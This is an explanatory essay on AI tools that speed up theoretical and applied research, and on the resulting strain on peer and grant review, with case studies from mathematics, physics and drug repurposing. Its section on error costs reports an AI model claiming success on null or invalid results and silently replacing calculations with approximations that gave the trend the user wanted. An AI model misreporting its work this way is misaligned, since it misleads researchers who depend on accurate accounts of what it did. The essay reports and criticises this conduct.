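# Cheaper Research with AI: Working Out and Applying Scientific Results, and the Strain on Peer Review

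## How does a theoretical result reach use, and who checks it on the way?

AI tools can now do much of the desk work needed to put a theoretical result to practical use. They can fill in the steps of a proof, extend a result to further cases, write simulation code, or look for unsolved problems that suit a known method. They also make research papers and grant proposals easy to write, but the people who check them are few and mostly unpaid.

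Most of these tools are large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on huge amounts of text. They can write, reason, program and answer questions. An AI agent is an LLM that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as web search and code execution. According to *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026), one recent system generated research ideas, wrote and ran the code, analysed the experiments, drafted the manuscripts and reviewed them, but only in narrow machine-learning settings.

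### From Radon's formula to the CT scanner

A theoretical result reaches use in roughly four stages. The first is the result itself, such as a theorem. The second is technical elaboration, which makes the result usable: completing proofs, generalising, computing cases, finding out whether the answer holds up when the data are imperfect, and writing code. The third is application-finding, which means matching an existing result or method to a practical problem it could help solve. The fourth is testing and adoption, when people build the device, try it out and persuade others to buy it. The stages overlap and don't always come in this order. Computed tomography (CT), which turns X-ray measurements into pictures of slices through the body, went through all four.

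The result dates from 1917, when the Austrian mathematician Johann Radon proved that one can recover a function from its integrals along straight lines. Picture a flat slab whose density varies from place to place. Nobody can look inside, but somebody has measured the total density along every straight line through it. By Radon's theorem those totals fix the density at every point. Write $p(l,\theta)$ for the total along the line at distance $l$ from the centre, where $\theta$ is the direction of the perpendicular from the centre to the line. The density at the point with polar coordinates $(r,\varphi)$ is then

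$$f(r,\varphi)=\frac{1}{4\pi^2}\int_0^{2\pi}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{1}{r\cos(\theta-\varphi)-l}\;\frac{\partial p(l,\theta)}{\partial l}\,dl\,d\theta .$$

For each direction, the formula takes the rate at which the total changes as the line slides sideways, divides it by the signed distance from the line to the point of interest, and adds up the results over all lines and all directions. Wininger (2012), in *On the Foundations of X-Ray Computed Tomography in Medicine*, points out that a simple way to compute this is to replace both integrals with sums and the derivative with the difference between neighbouring measurements. This is a small piece of technical elaboration.

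Others rediscovered versions of the theorem for their own purposes. The statisticians Harald Cramér and Herman Wold did so in the mid-1930s. In 1936 the astronomer Viktor Ambartsumian used a version to work out how stars move through space from their speeds along the line of sight. By Wininger's account, he heard about Radon two years after publishing.

Allan Cormack, a physicist in Cape Town, came to the problem through hospital work. In his Nobel lecture, *Early Two-Dimensional Reconstruction and Recent Topics Stemming from It*, Cormack (1979) recalled spending a day and a half a week at a local hospital in the first half of 1956. The staff there planned radiotherapy with dose charts that treated the body as uniform. To plan better, they needed a map of how strongly each bit of tissue absorbs radiation. If a beam enters the body with intensity $I_0$ and leaves with intensity $I$, then $\ln(I_0/I)$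 equals the total absorption along its path. Measuring enough beams therefore gives the totals in Radon's theorem, with absorption in place of density.

Cormack found no solution in the literature or by asking mathematicians, so he derived one himself, working on it intermittently for years. His first general formulas were mathematically sound but worked poorly on noisy measurements, so he developed others that could handle noise. In the summer of 1963 he and an undergraduate tested the method on a disc of aluminium and plastic that imitated a skull containing two tumours, and the computed values closely matched the true ones. He published the work in 1963 and 1964 to "virtually no response". The most interesting request for a copy came from a Swiss avalanche research centre.

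Cormack learned of Radon's theorem only in the early 1970s, though mathematicians had known it all along. *A Duality in Integral Geometry; Some Generalizations of the Radon Transform* (Helgason, 1964), published in the same year as Cormack's second paper, credits Radon in its first sentence. This was a serious failure to connect a known theorem to a use, though knowing the theorem in 1956 would have spared Cormack only the derivation. He would still have had to deal with the noise, and later with the indifference to his work.

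Godfrey Hounsfield, the engineer at the British electronics company EMI who got CT into hospitals, started without knowing of either man's work. *How CT happened* (Schulz, Stein and Pelc, 2021) tells the story in detail. In late 1967 Hounsfield reconstructed a three-by-three grid of numbers by hand, and by December he and a colleague had a program that could do eight-by-eight. It took almost four more years to scan a patient. The UK health department turned down his first request, for £10,000, and later gave £2,500, which EMI roughly matched. His first test rig, built with parts from a lathe, needed nine days for one scan. Leading radiologists, who cared above all about fine detail, discouraged him when he visited them in February 1970. The first live patient was scanned on 1 October 1971, and orders followed after talks in New York and Chicago the next year.

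A group at Siemens had the same idea in 1967 but dropped it because they wanted pictures as sharp as ordinary X-ray film, and no computer of the time could do the necessary calculations.

For a theoretical result, the first three stages are mostly desk work, and testing and adoption mostly are not. The division isn't exact. Cormack came across the problem because he was working in a radiology department, and nobody can test a reconstruction formula for long without real measurements. People also disagree about what held CT back. Cormack thought Ambartsumian's calculation, done without a computer, showed that tomography might have helped diagnose brain tumours as early as 1936. Schulz and colleagues hold that CT could not have become widely practical without the cheap minicomputers that arrived around 1970. One famous case can't show how delays usually divide between desk work and later stages,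 but here the desk work Hounsfield needed to start took weeks, and the rest took years.

### How a paper gets checked

Authors are the first to check their own papers, and AI adds to that work while reducing other work. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), an economic model of peer review, cites a survey in which 46% of the scientists who said AI saves them time spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

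Many authors then post the paper as a preprint, making it public before peer review. The best-known preprint server is arXiv, which covers physics, mathematics, computer science and neighbouring fields. It relies on hundreds of volunteer moderators, who check that a submission is in the right subject area and likely to interest professional researchers, but not whether it is correct. According to *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv's description of the job, a moderator may check ten papers in about ten minutes on a typical day. If a paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and the paper is posted.

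Submitting the paper to a journal starts the slower process. An editor reads it and may reject it without consulting anyone, which is called desk rejection. Otherwise the paper goes to peer review, in which the editor asks other researchers in the field, usually two or more, to report on whether the work is sound and worth publishing. The editor weighs the reports and rejects the paper, accepts it or asks for changes. A revised version often goes back to a reviewer.

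Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimate how much time researchers spend on peer review. They estimate that out of every 100 submissions, editors reject 45 without review, reject 25 after review and accept 30. Accepted papers get three reviews on average and papers rejected after review get two, at about six hours per review. That makes 140 reviews and 840 hours per 100 submissions, or 28 hours per published article. For the 4.7 million articles published in 2020, the total is about 130 million hours. Aczel and colleagues call the acceptance and rejection rates speculative, and the six hours are self-reported by reviewers. But they deliberately chose low values, so the true total is probably higher.

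Authors also resubmit rejected papers to other journals. Aczel and colleagues estimate that the average published article goes to two journals before one accepts it, so two sets of reviewers may check much the same manuscript.

### How a grant proposal gets checked

In a grant proposal a researcher asks for money for work that has yet to happen, so reviewers have to judge a plan. The usual procedure worldwide, as UKRI's *Review of peer review* (2023) sets it out, begins with the funder's staff checking that the application is eligible. Two or three outside experts review it, a panel ranks it against the others, and the funder's leadership signs off. (UKRI, short for UK Research and Innovation, is Britain's main public research funder.)

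At the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UKRI, a proposal needs highly supportive comments from at least two reviewers before it goes to a panel, and the applicant has 14 days to answer the reviewers, according to EPSRC's *Introduction to reviewing proposals*. Usually two panel members then present each proposal to the rest. The University of Leeds' guide for applicants, *After submission*, warns that these members get a couple of weeks to prepare and may not be specialists in the applicant's field. Under UKRI's *How we make decisions*, the panel's scores determine which of three tiers a proposal falls into. UKRI gives the top tier priority and rules out the bottom one. It funds proposals from the middle tier with whatever money remains, sometimes choosing them by random draw.

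Applicants do most of the work in grant peer review. Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, surveyed applicants, reviewers and panellists at two UK research councils in 2022 and 2023. One application cost about £24,400 in people's time, or 3% of the average sum requested. Because only 23% of applications succeeded, this works out to 13% of the money awarded. Applicants bore 89% of the cost, reviewers 7% and panellists 4%. The median lead applicant spent 25 days on an application. Only 11% of the people contacted replied, so these estimates are rough.

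Those 25 days also encourage self-screening, in which authors decide not to submit work they think will fail. Someone who would be risking a month of work on a one-in-four chance will often drop a weak idea, and this takes no reviewer time. Papers have worked in a similar way. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* notes that a coherent manuscript used to take a lot of work to prepare, so its existence was a weak signal of effort and selectivity.

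### Why the checking runs on donated time

Journals mostly get reviewers' work free, while universities pay the reviewers' salaries. Aczel and colleagues found exceptions, such as medical journals that pay statistical reviewers and finance journals that pay for quick reports. They estimated that American reviewers' time was worth over $1.5 billion in 2020. Universities expect their staff to review, but Aczel and colleagues knew of none with an explicit policy on how many hours to spend on it. Grant reviewing draws on the same people. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, writes that early-career researchers do much of the reviewing, while Aczel and colleagues say editors turn disproportionately to senior ones.

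Finding more reviewers is hard because the people who can judge a specialised result are mostly those working on similar ones. In the model in *The Verification Bottleneck*, they decide whether to volunteer by weighing how much they expect reviewing to contribute to science against other uses of their time. No fee rises with submissions, so nothing automatically attracts new reviewers, and editors were already struggling to find enough before LLMs arrived.

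### Two claims about cheap desk work

Many theoretical results may lie unused because nobody has the time to work them out or the breadth of knowledge to see where they apply. The optimistic view is that AI removes this bottleneck. An LLM trained on both integral geometry and hospital physics might have pointed Cormack to Radon's work in an afternoon, then written the code and tested it on simulated noise. AI should bring more applications if this kind of work is what usually holds results back, but the gain will be much smaller if the usual delay is more like Hounsfield's four years of raising money, building equipment and talking to sceptical radiologists.

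*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), a set of case studies by Google researchers using the company's own LLM, reports that AI speeds up technical work but predicts a crisis in peer review as the bottleneck moves from producing ideas to verifying them. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* argues that if each researcher can produce *k* times as many plausible manuscripts while reviewers' capacity stays the same, the checking time available per manuscript falls to about 1/*k* of what it was. This assumes that authors submit the extra manuscripts and that no one finds a faster way to check them. The Google researchers hope to speed up checking by using the same models to help with reviewing.

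## Does AI make it cheaper to work out a result in detail?

Yes, often by a large factor, provided an expert is there to notice when the answer is wrong. Most of the detailed evidence comes from two collections in which researchers describe what they asked an LLM to do and what they got back. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, cover mathematics, physics and biology, mostly using GPT-5 Pro, a version of OpenAI's model that takes longer over each answer. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* deals mainly with theoretical computer science. Half of the GPT-5 collection's authors work at OpenAI, and Google researchers led the Gemini one. Both collections report cases that worked, so they show what AI can do but not how often it succeeds. Newer models are also better than the ones they used.

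### Proofs, special cases and counterexamples

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at the Collège de France and Cambridge, had a partial idea for proving that a sequence of functions converges to a limit. He needed a compact set containing all of them (roughly, a set in which every infinite sequence has a part that converges). He guessed that he could get one by taking every function that lies under a bell-shaped Gaussian curve and whose Fourier transform, its breakdown into frequencies, lies under one too. GPT-5 returned a proof of this guess in 22 seconds, using a lemma that Gowers had never heard of but looked up and found to be real. He estimates that this saved him one to three hours.

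Gowers had asked the wrong question, because his condition was so strict that only multiples of a single Gaussian met it, as a research student on the project noticed. He then asked about a looser condition, and GPT-5 gave a false counterexample, which he believed until he sat down to write about the episode. GPT-5 Pro then gave the opposite answer. It first cited a paper that doesn't exist and, after Gowers complained, cited a real and relevant paper but named the wrong authors.

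This back-and-forth is normal. The Gemini collection recommends writing out the strategy of a proof, having the model fill in one small lemma at a time, and pointing out each mistake specifically, because a model rarely solves a deep problem in one go.

Sometimes the human does the detailed work. Paul Erdős asked how large a set of whole numbers can be if, for any $a$ and $b$ in the set, $ab+1$ is divisible by the square of a prime. The largest such set is conjectured to be the numbers that leave remainder 7 when divided by 25, which make up 4% of all whole numbers. A simple argument shows that the set can contain at most about 10.5% of them. GPT-5 Pro suggested using a single number outside the conjectured pattern to constrain all the others, which lowers the limit to about 5.5% for any set containing such a number. Its attempts to go further contained numerous errors. Bubeck and colleagues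 report that Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke did the remaining casework themselves and completed the proof, with help from comments other mathematicians had posted online.

For extending a theorem, Sébastien Bubeck, then at OpenAI, set up a neat test. Gradient descent minimises a function $f$ by taking repeated steps downhill, $x_{k+1}=x_k-\eta\nabla f(x_k)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. A recent preprint asked when each step lowers $f$ by no more than the step before. For convex functions whose slope changes at a rate of at most $L$, its first version proved this for $\eta$ up to $1/L$ and showed that it can fail above $1.75/L$. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro that version and asked for a better bound. After seventeen and a half minutes he had a proof for $\eta$ up to $1.5/L$. If $D_k$ is the drop at step $k$ and $g_k$ the gradient there, the proof comes down to

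$$D_k-D_{k+1}\;\ge\;\Big(\frac{3}{2L}-\eta\Big)\,\|g_{k+1}-g_k\|^2 ,$$

and the right-hand side can't be negative when $\eta\le 3/(2L)$. Bubeck checked the proof and thinks most experts would have needed a few days to find it. It closed two-thirds of the gap. The preprint's human authors had already closed all of it in their second version, which Bubeck had withheld. An internal OpenAI model that could run for a few hours later reached $1.75/L$ from the bare question. This was the first paper he tried, so at least this case isn't the one success among many failures.

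Robert Scherrer, a physicist at Vanderbilt University, needed a special case. He works on cosmic strings, hypothetical thread-like defects left over from the early universe. A loop of string would give off gravitational waves at a series of frequencies, numbered $n=1,2,3$ and so on, and he wanted the power $P_n$ at each. After roughly six months he had a formula for large even $n$, for square loops only:

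$$P_n=\frac{128\,G\mu^2}{\pi^2n^2}\,\big[\gamma+\ln\pi+\ln n\big],$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $\mu$ the string's mass per unit length and $\gamma\approx0.577$ is Euler's constant. His method didn't work for odd $n$, so he gave that case to GPT-5 Pro. The first attempt ran for several hours with no result and he killed it. He tried again, mentioning this time that he and a student had published a solution for even $n$. Forty minutes later he had the same formula for large odd $n$, reached by a quite different method, along with a correction for small $n$ and a table comparing the formula with numerical values.

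Comparing six months with forty minutes is unfair because Scherrer already knew from his own work what the answer should look like, his prompt mentioned a published solution to a closely related problem, and the general case of a rectangular loop of any proportions remained to be done. Still, he got a result that he would have included in his earlier paper, and he says he has a stock of similar unsolved problems from a 40-year career.

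Alex Lupsasca, of Vanderbilt and OpenAI, asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole. After five minutes it answered that there were only trivial ones. He then gave it the same problem in flat space, a much easier special case, which took ten minutes. When he repeated the original question, it found the right symmetries in eighteen minutes. Lupsasca knew the first answer was wrong because he had recently found the symmetries himself. Someone who didn't already know them would have had a confident wrong answer and no particular reason to try the easier case.

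LLMs are often good at finding counterexamples, at least to precisely stated ideas. Gowers was trying to build networks that look random but lack the large cliques (groups in which every point links to every other) found in random networks. He proposed two constructions, and for each one GPT-5 Pro returned within seconds an easy test to distinguish it from a random network. When he turned the problem around and asked an open-ended question, the answers didn't help. Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026), in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, also count systematic counterexample search among the things software can now do. They add that most of the conjectures AI generates are trivial, already known or false, so people still have to decide which are worth pursuing.

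### Simulation code and errors in a draft

Brian Spears, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, wanted a simplified model of how burning spreads through fusion fuel, from a hot centre into the cold, dense layer around it. He supplied the question, the layout of the fuel, a list of physical effects to include and his hunch that some density profile between hot and cold would work best. GPT-5 Pro supplied equations, physical constants and working code within minutes. He thinks writing the code himself would have taken a few days. He spent a few hours adjusting the starting conditions by hand to find ones at which the fuel neither exploded nor fizzled. After about six hours in total, he had a map of burn speed for different profiles and a theoretical rule that roughly predicted the speed.

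*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* describes a way to automate some of that supervision. The model proposes a derivation and writes code to test it numerically. Any error messages go straight back to the model, which abandons approaches that fail. Google's researchers used this loop to derive exact formulas for cosmic-string spectra, the subject Scherrer had been working on. This method only helps where a calculation can expose the mistake.

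To find errors in a draft, the Google researchers used a different routine, because simply asking the model to review a complex proof often produced superficial comments. They got better results when the model wrote a review, checked that review for faults it had made up, and revised it, repeating these steps several times. They applied this routine to a preprint announcing a major result in cryptography, a way to build SNARGs (very short proofs that a computer has done a calculation correctly) from a widely used assumption called learning with errors. The model found a fatal flaw that human reviewers had at first missed. The paper's definition required perfect consistency, meaning that a certain property always holds, but its construction achieved only statistical consistency, meaning that the property holds except with a tiny probability.

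### What was left to do after the Jacobian counterexample

A polynomial map in three dimensions takes a point $(z_1,z_2,z_3)$ to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, nearby points never land on the same spot, so the map can be undone locally. The Jacobian conjecture held that another polynomial map then always undoes it everywhere.

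On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that this is false in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. The map is

$$F=\Big((1+z_1z_2)^3z_3+z_2^2(1+z_1z_2)(4+3z_1z_2),$$
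$$z_2+3z_1(1+z_1z_2)^2z_3+3z_1z_2^2(4+3z_1z_2),$$
$$2z_1-3z_1^2z_2-z_1^3z_3\Big).$$

Anyone can check it in minutes. The determinant is $-2$ at every point, which a computer algebra program can confirm at once. $F$ sends three different points, $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$, to the same point, $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$, so it has no inverse. At the second point, for example, $1+z_1z_2=-\tfrac12$ and $4+3z_1z_2=-\tfrac12$, so the first coordinate is $-\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac{13}{2}+\tfrac94\cdot\tfrac14=-\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16}=-\tfrac14$, and the other two are zero. Ramos and colleagues' formal proof, in which a computer checks every step, is dated the day of the announcement.

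So the result was certain, but nobody could see from the formula why it worked. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, addressed this the next day in a blog post, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The determinant of a polynomial map of degree seven could have degree up to 18, with 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one, all of which must be zero. (Tao's post has 1,299, a small error.) Each of the map's three components has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find such a map. Others had already found a geometric explanation, and Tao rewrote it with as little algebraic geometry and as few unexplained coincidences as he could.

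He starts by multiplying a linear polynomial, $L=az+bw$, by a quadratic one, $Q=cz^2+dzw+ew^2$. The product is a cubic, and a typical cubic splits into three linear factors, $L_1L_2L_3$. That leaves three ways to get the same cubic: $L_1$ times $L_2L_3$, $L_2$ times $L_1L_3$, or $L_3$ times $L_1L_2$. This is where the three points with one destination come from. One can also double $L$ and halve $Q$ without changing the product, and Tao removes this freedom by requiring

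$$a^2e-abd+b^2c=1 .$$

The left-hand side is zero exactly when $L$ and $Q$ share a root, so the equation prevents them from sharing one. If $L$ and $Q$ change very slightly, the root of $L$ stays well away from the roots of $Q$, and the cubic still shows which root came from which polynomial. Multiplication is therefore one-to-one near each pair $L$, $Q$ but three-to-one overall, which the conjecture ruled out.

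The pairs $(L,Q)$ still have to form something equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Five coefficients and one condition leave four dimensions, so Tao keeps only the pairs whose product has a $z^2w$ coefficient of 1, which means $ad+bc=1$. When $a$ isn't zero, the two equations determine $d$ and $e$:

$$d=\frac{1-bc}{a},\qquad e=\frac{1+abd-b^2c}{a^2}.$$

These formulas break down at $a=0$, where the two conditions reduce to $b^2c=1$ and $bc=1$, which force $b=c=1$ and leave $d$ and $e$ free. Setting $b=1+ay$ and $c=1-\tfrac32ay+a^2z$, where $y$ and $z$ now denote new coordinates, makes the divisions by $a$ exact, so all five coefficients become polynomials in $a$, $y$ and $z$. Multiplying $L$ by $Q$ in these coordinates gives Alpöge's map, apart from trivial changes of variable.

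Tao's account doesn't explain everything. Up to symmetry, he could have taken three kinds of slice, and he has no fully satisfactory geometric reason why only one of them works. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, take another approach, which explains which products of variables appear in the map but not their coefficients. The two-dimensional conjecture is still open.

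A mathematician working on the two-dimensional case or looking for other counterexamples can do much more with Tao's version than with the formula alone, because Tao's version has parts that can be varied. AI probably reduced the work at this stage too. Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations, but he chose what needed explaining and what would count as an explanation.

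### What the errors cost

Errors in the search for the Jacobian counterexample did little harm because a wrong map would have failed a check within minutes. Most detailed work can't be checked so quickly. In his account of his six hours with GPT-5 Pro, Spears alternates between delight and exasperation. The model anticipated data he was about to ask for, and when he pointed to a specific fault, it often produced a sophisticated fix. It also reported success when its results were null, noisy or invalid, put in what he calls "numerical duct tape", and replaced detailed calculations, without telling him, with approximations that gave the trend he wanted. He warns that users need enough expertise to catch these problems and enough stubbornness to keep pushing.

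Even Spears may have missed some errors. In his write-up, alpha particles from fusion carry heat away from where they start, and the fuel loses energy as radiation. Bubeck and colleagues print what they present as the complete code behind his map. In that code, the alpha heat stays where the fusion happens, and a function that computes the particles' range is never used. The radiation constant is so small that the loss never reaches $10^{-23}$ watts per cubic metre, which is effectively zero. The printed code may not be exactly what ran. If it is, the match between simulation and theory, which Spears took as his safeguard against a hallucinated result, is not evidence about either effect.

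His estimate of the saving is also too high. He says his six hours replaced six person-months of work by himself and two postdocs, a factor of about 1,000. But six person-months is around 1,000 hours of full-time work, so the factor is nearer 170. That would still be an enormous saving, but nobody did the longer version to compare.

A correct answer can also mislead. Another group in the GPT-5 collection got an elegant proof about error-correcting codes from the model and believed they had settled a question that had interested them for years. The mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same proof nearly three years earlier, and GPT-5 had reproduced it without naming him. When the group learned of Alon's paper and made a fresh query, GPT-5 found it.

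*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a project by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT researchers, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. In the same survey, 46% said they spend over a quarter of their saved time on checking. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and three-quarters, so checking at that rate reduces the gain substantially but doesn't cancel it. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

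I trust the seven hours less than the 46%, because people have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI, and they guess badly. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, points to its own study from early 2025, in which people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but that doesn't help people estimate how long work they never did would have taken. The time estimate in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) is also a guess. Climate scientists who wrote an assessment with an AI assistant guessed afterwards that a comparable task without it would take from 100 to over 200 person-hours. None of them fully trusted the assistant, and they added most of the final report's content themselves.

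Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, asking for clarification, checking or revision. They did so more often when a request needed more expertise, which suggests that the saving is smallest on the most specialised work. They may have checked the answers to the other two-thirds outside the chat, for example by reading a proof on paper or running the code.

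### What beginners lose

Research students and postdocs do most of the work that AI makes cheaper. Spears put his saving at two postdocs, one for theory and one for numerics, and Scherrer wrote his earlier cosmic-string paper with a graduate student. Supervisors give beginners lemmas, special cases and simulation code partly because they can manage this work and learn from it. Someone who has written and debugged a few simulations is far more likely to notice a bad one. If beginners stop doing this work, fewer people will later be able to catch the errors that make AI's help risky. In *Science Needs Scientists*, the physicist Iulia Georgescu makes the related argument that discovery is not the same as understanding.

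Gowers compares the problem to calculators, which people use much better if they can do the sums themselves. He is comfortable giving an LLM a task when he has a good idea of how he would do it and could almost certainly finish it given time. That covers a lot of mathematics for Gowers but very little for a first-year student, so if everyone followed this rule, beginners would not use AI for most of what it does well.

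Burtsev and colleagues are less worried. They say that calculators and computer algebra raised the level of mathematics, and they expect AI to do the same. The comparison is imperfect because an LLM, unlike a calculator, can give a plausible wrong answer with an invented reference. Students can still learn from an LLM's mistakes. In Gowers's project, one of his two research students, not GPT-5, saw that his first condition was too strict, and his human collaborators also pointed out that even the final compactness result might not be enough for the proof. Gowers also thinks an LLM can act as a knowledgeable supervisor, which could help even more when a student's own supervisor has only an hour a week to spare.

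Tao described his digestion as an exercise for himself. Students could also benefit from taking a result that is certainly true, finding out why, and rebuilding it from simpler parts, but only if they try before asking for the answer. There is some reason to think the people who most need to check AI output will check it least. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, in which confidence in doing a task unaided and confidence in the tool had opposite associations with how critically people evaluated its output. It seems likely that people with more confidence in their own ability check more, so students who have never done the task by hand may check less.

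## Can AI find uses for results that already exist?

Allan Cormack searched the literature in the 1950s and asked mathematicians about his problem, but still missed a theorem that had been in print for nearly forty years. People who know a method and people with a problem it would solve usually read different journals, go to different conferences and use different words for the same thing, and it is nobody's job to search both fields. An LLM's training data covers both, so it should be well suited to finding applications, and AI systems have suggested matches that held up in tests on cells in a dish. None of the AI-suggested matches described below has yet reached a patient or a working product.

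Medicine has some well-documented delays in putting known results to use. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug that blocks an enzyme called BRAF. Biologists understood how it worked by 2010. Ten years later, researchers screening large numbers of compounds found that it also protects hearing by blocking the same enzyme. The paper also reports a lag of 22 years for a new use of ketamine and 13 for KarXT, a schizophrenia drug. Ghareeb and colleagues picked examples that worked and left out equally logical matches between drug and disease that would have failed, so the list shows that the literature contains some undiscovered uses but not how many.

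### Fish oil and cold fingers

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published a medical hypothesis that he had put together entirely from other people's papers. It concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes clamp shut in the cold. His paper, *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, goes from A to B to C:

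1. **A to B.** One group of papers reported that eating fish oil (A) makes blood thinner, makes platelets less likely to clump together and makes blood vessels less prone to constrict (B).
2. **B to C.** Another group reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome (C) tend to have thick blood, sticky platelets and vessels that constrict too readily.
3. **A to C.** So fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome. Nobody had published this, and the two groups of papers hardly ever cited each other.

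The conclusion was still a guess, because thick blood might be a by-product of the syndrome rather than a cause, or fish oil might thin it too little to matter.

A clinical test appeared within three years. In the double-blind trial reported in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), 32 patients took twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. The researchers exposed the patients' hands to water as cold as 10 °C and timed how long blood flow in a finger took to stop. After six weeks, the median time in the fish-oil group had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, the kind that occurs without another disease, benefited. Of these, five of 11 on fish oil no longer had an attack at one of the later visits, compared with one of nine on olive oil. The published p-value for that comparison (the chance of seeing a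 difference at least this large if fish oil had no effect) is 0.05. An exact test on the same counts gives about 0.16, so the trial supports Swanson's idea but does not settle it.

Swanson's reasoning is easy to automate, but it produces far too many candidates to test, and choosing among them is hard. If a disease has 50 known features and each responds to 100 known substances, there are up to 5,000 substances to consider, and nearly all of them will be useless.

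### How Robin looked for an eye drug

FutureHouse, a nonprofit AI laboratory in San Francisco, built a system called Robin that goes through similar steps using LLMs. Its first subject was dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness with few treatments. Robin started with only the name of the disease. Its agents found and summarised 151 papers, and from the summaries Robin proposed ten mechanisms that might drive the disease, each with a laboratory test. An LLM then compared the proposals in pairs. The top-ranked proposal concerned the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells at the back of the eye that swallow debris. The cells do this less well in people with the disease, so a drug that helps them do it better might help.

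That gave Robin its B. To find an A, it reviewed about 400 papers and listed 30 existing drugs that might boost the clearing. According to *Put the Lab in the Loop*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, it favoured drugs that were already on sale and had never been used for this disease. Another agent wrote a report on each drug, including its drawbacks, and an LLM ranked the reports in a tournament.

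A standard way to turn such pairwise verdicts into a ranking gives each candidate $i$ a strength $s_i$, assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j},$$

and picks the strengths that best fit the verdicts. Thirty candidates make 435 possible pairs, which is nothing for an LLM and very tedious for a specialist. But the ranking only measures how convincing each case looks on paper. Robin's judge weighed the scientific rationale, the drug's pharmacology and the quality of the supporting studies, so a drug that few people had studied started at a disadvantage.

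People did the laboratory work, testing the top five candidates on retinal cells. They used beads that light up once a cell has swallowed them, because the natural debris Robin had suggested was harder to get. One candidate worked, a research chemical called Y-27632 that blocks the enzyme ROCK. Robin then proposed measuring gene activity in the treated cells, which showed a threefold rise in the activity of a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. It also drew up a second list of drugs, of which the team tested ten. The best was ripasudil, which also blocks ROCK and is already used by doctors in Japan for glaucoma. In Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, FutureHouse says that the project took two and a half months, from the first idea for Robin to submitting the paper.

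The measured effect of ripasudil depended on who analysed the data. Robin's analysis in the 2025 preprint found that treated cells swallowed 7.5 times as much as untreated ones. A human analysis of the same experiment, in the preprint's supplement, found 1.75 times as much. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, a later account, gives closer figures of 1.89 for Robin and 1.75 for the humans. The measurement involves choosing which cells to count, and Ghareeb and colleagues warn that different choices can change the conclusion. Still, the preprint gives most prominence to Robin's figure, which is more than four times the human one, and its main text mentions the human figure only in brackets.

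Robin's match was a short step from published work. The team looked into why Robin had picked Y-27632 and found that its search had turned up a single paper showing that the chemical helps sluggish retinal cells from human donors clear debris. Other papers had already shown that this clearing fails in people with macular degeneration, so both halves of Swanson's argument were in print. Researchers had also suggested ROCK blockers for the wet form of the disease, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. White, one of Robin's developers, told The Scientist, in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, that people online were calling the idea obvious in retrospect, which he took as a good sign.

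Obviousness isn't much of an objection here, since the link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome is also obvious once someone has put the two groups of papers side by side. A larger problem is that the evidence lacks a comparison. Robin's developers tested fifteen candidates in the two rounds described in the preprint, and *Put the Lab in the Loop* counts two that proved effective. Nobody gave an eye specialist the same papers and asked for fifteen suggestions, or tested fifteen drugs picked at random from a pharmacy. Without such a comparison, it's hard to say how much Robin's ranking added.

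Nature published the work in May 2026. By then, according to FutureHouse's update, the team had also confirmed results in primary human retinal cells, which come directly from human tissue. Robin had suggested a second drug, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm and had never been given to a person. Neither drug has been given to patients with macular degeneration as part of this work.

### Google's Co-Scientist and leukaemia

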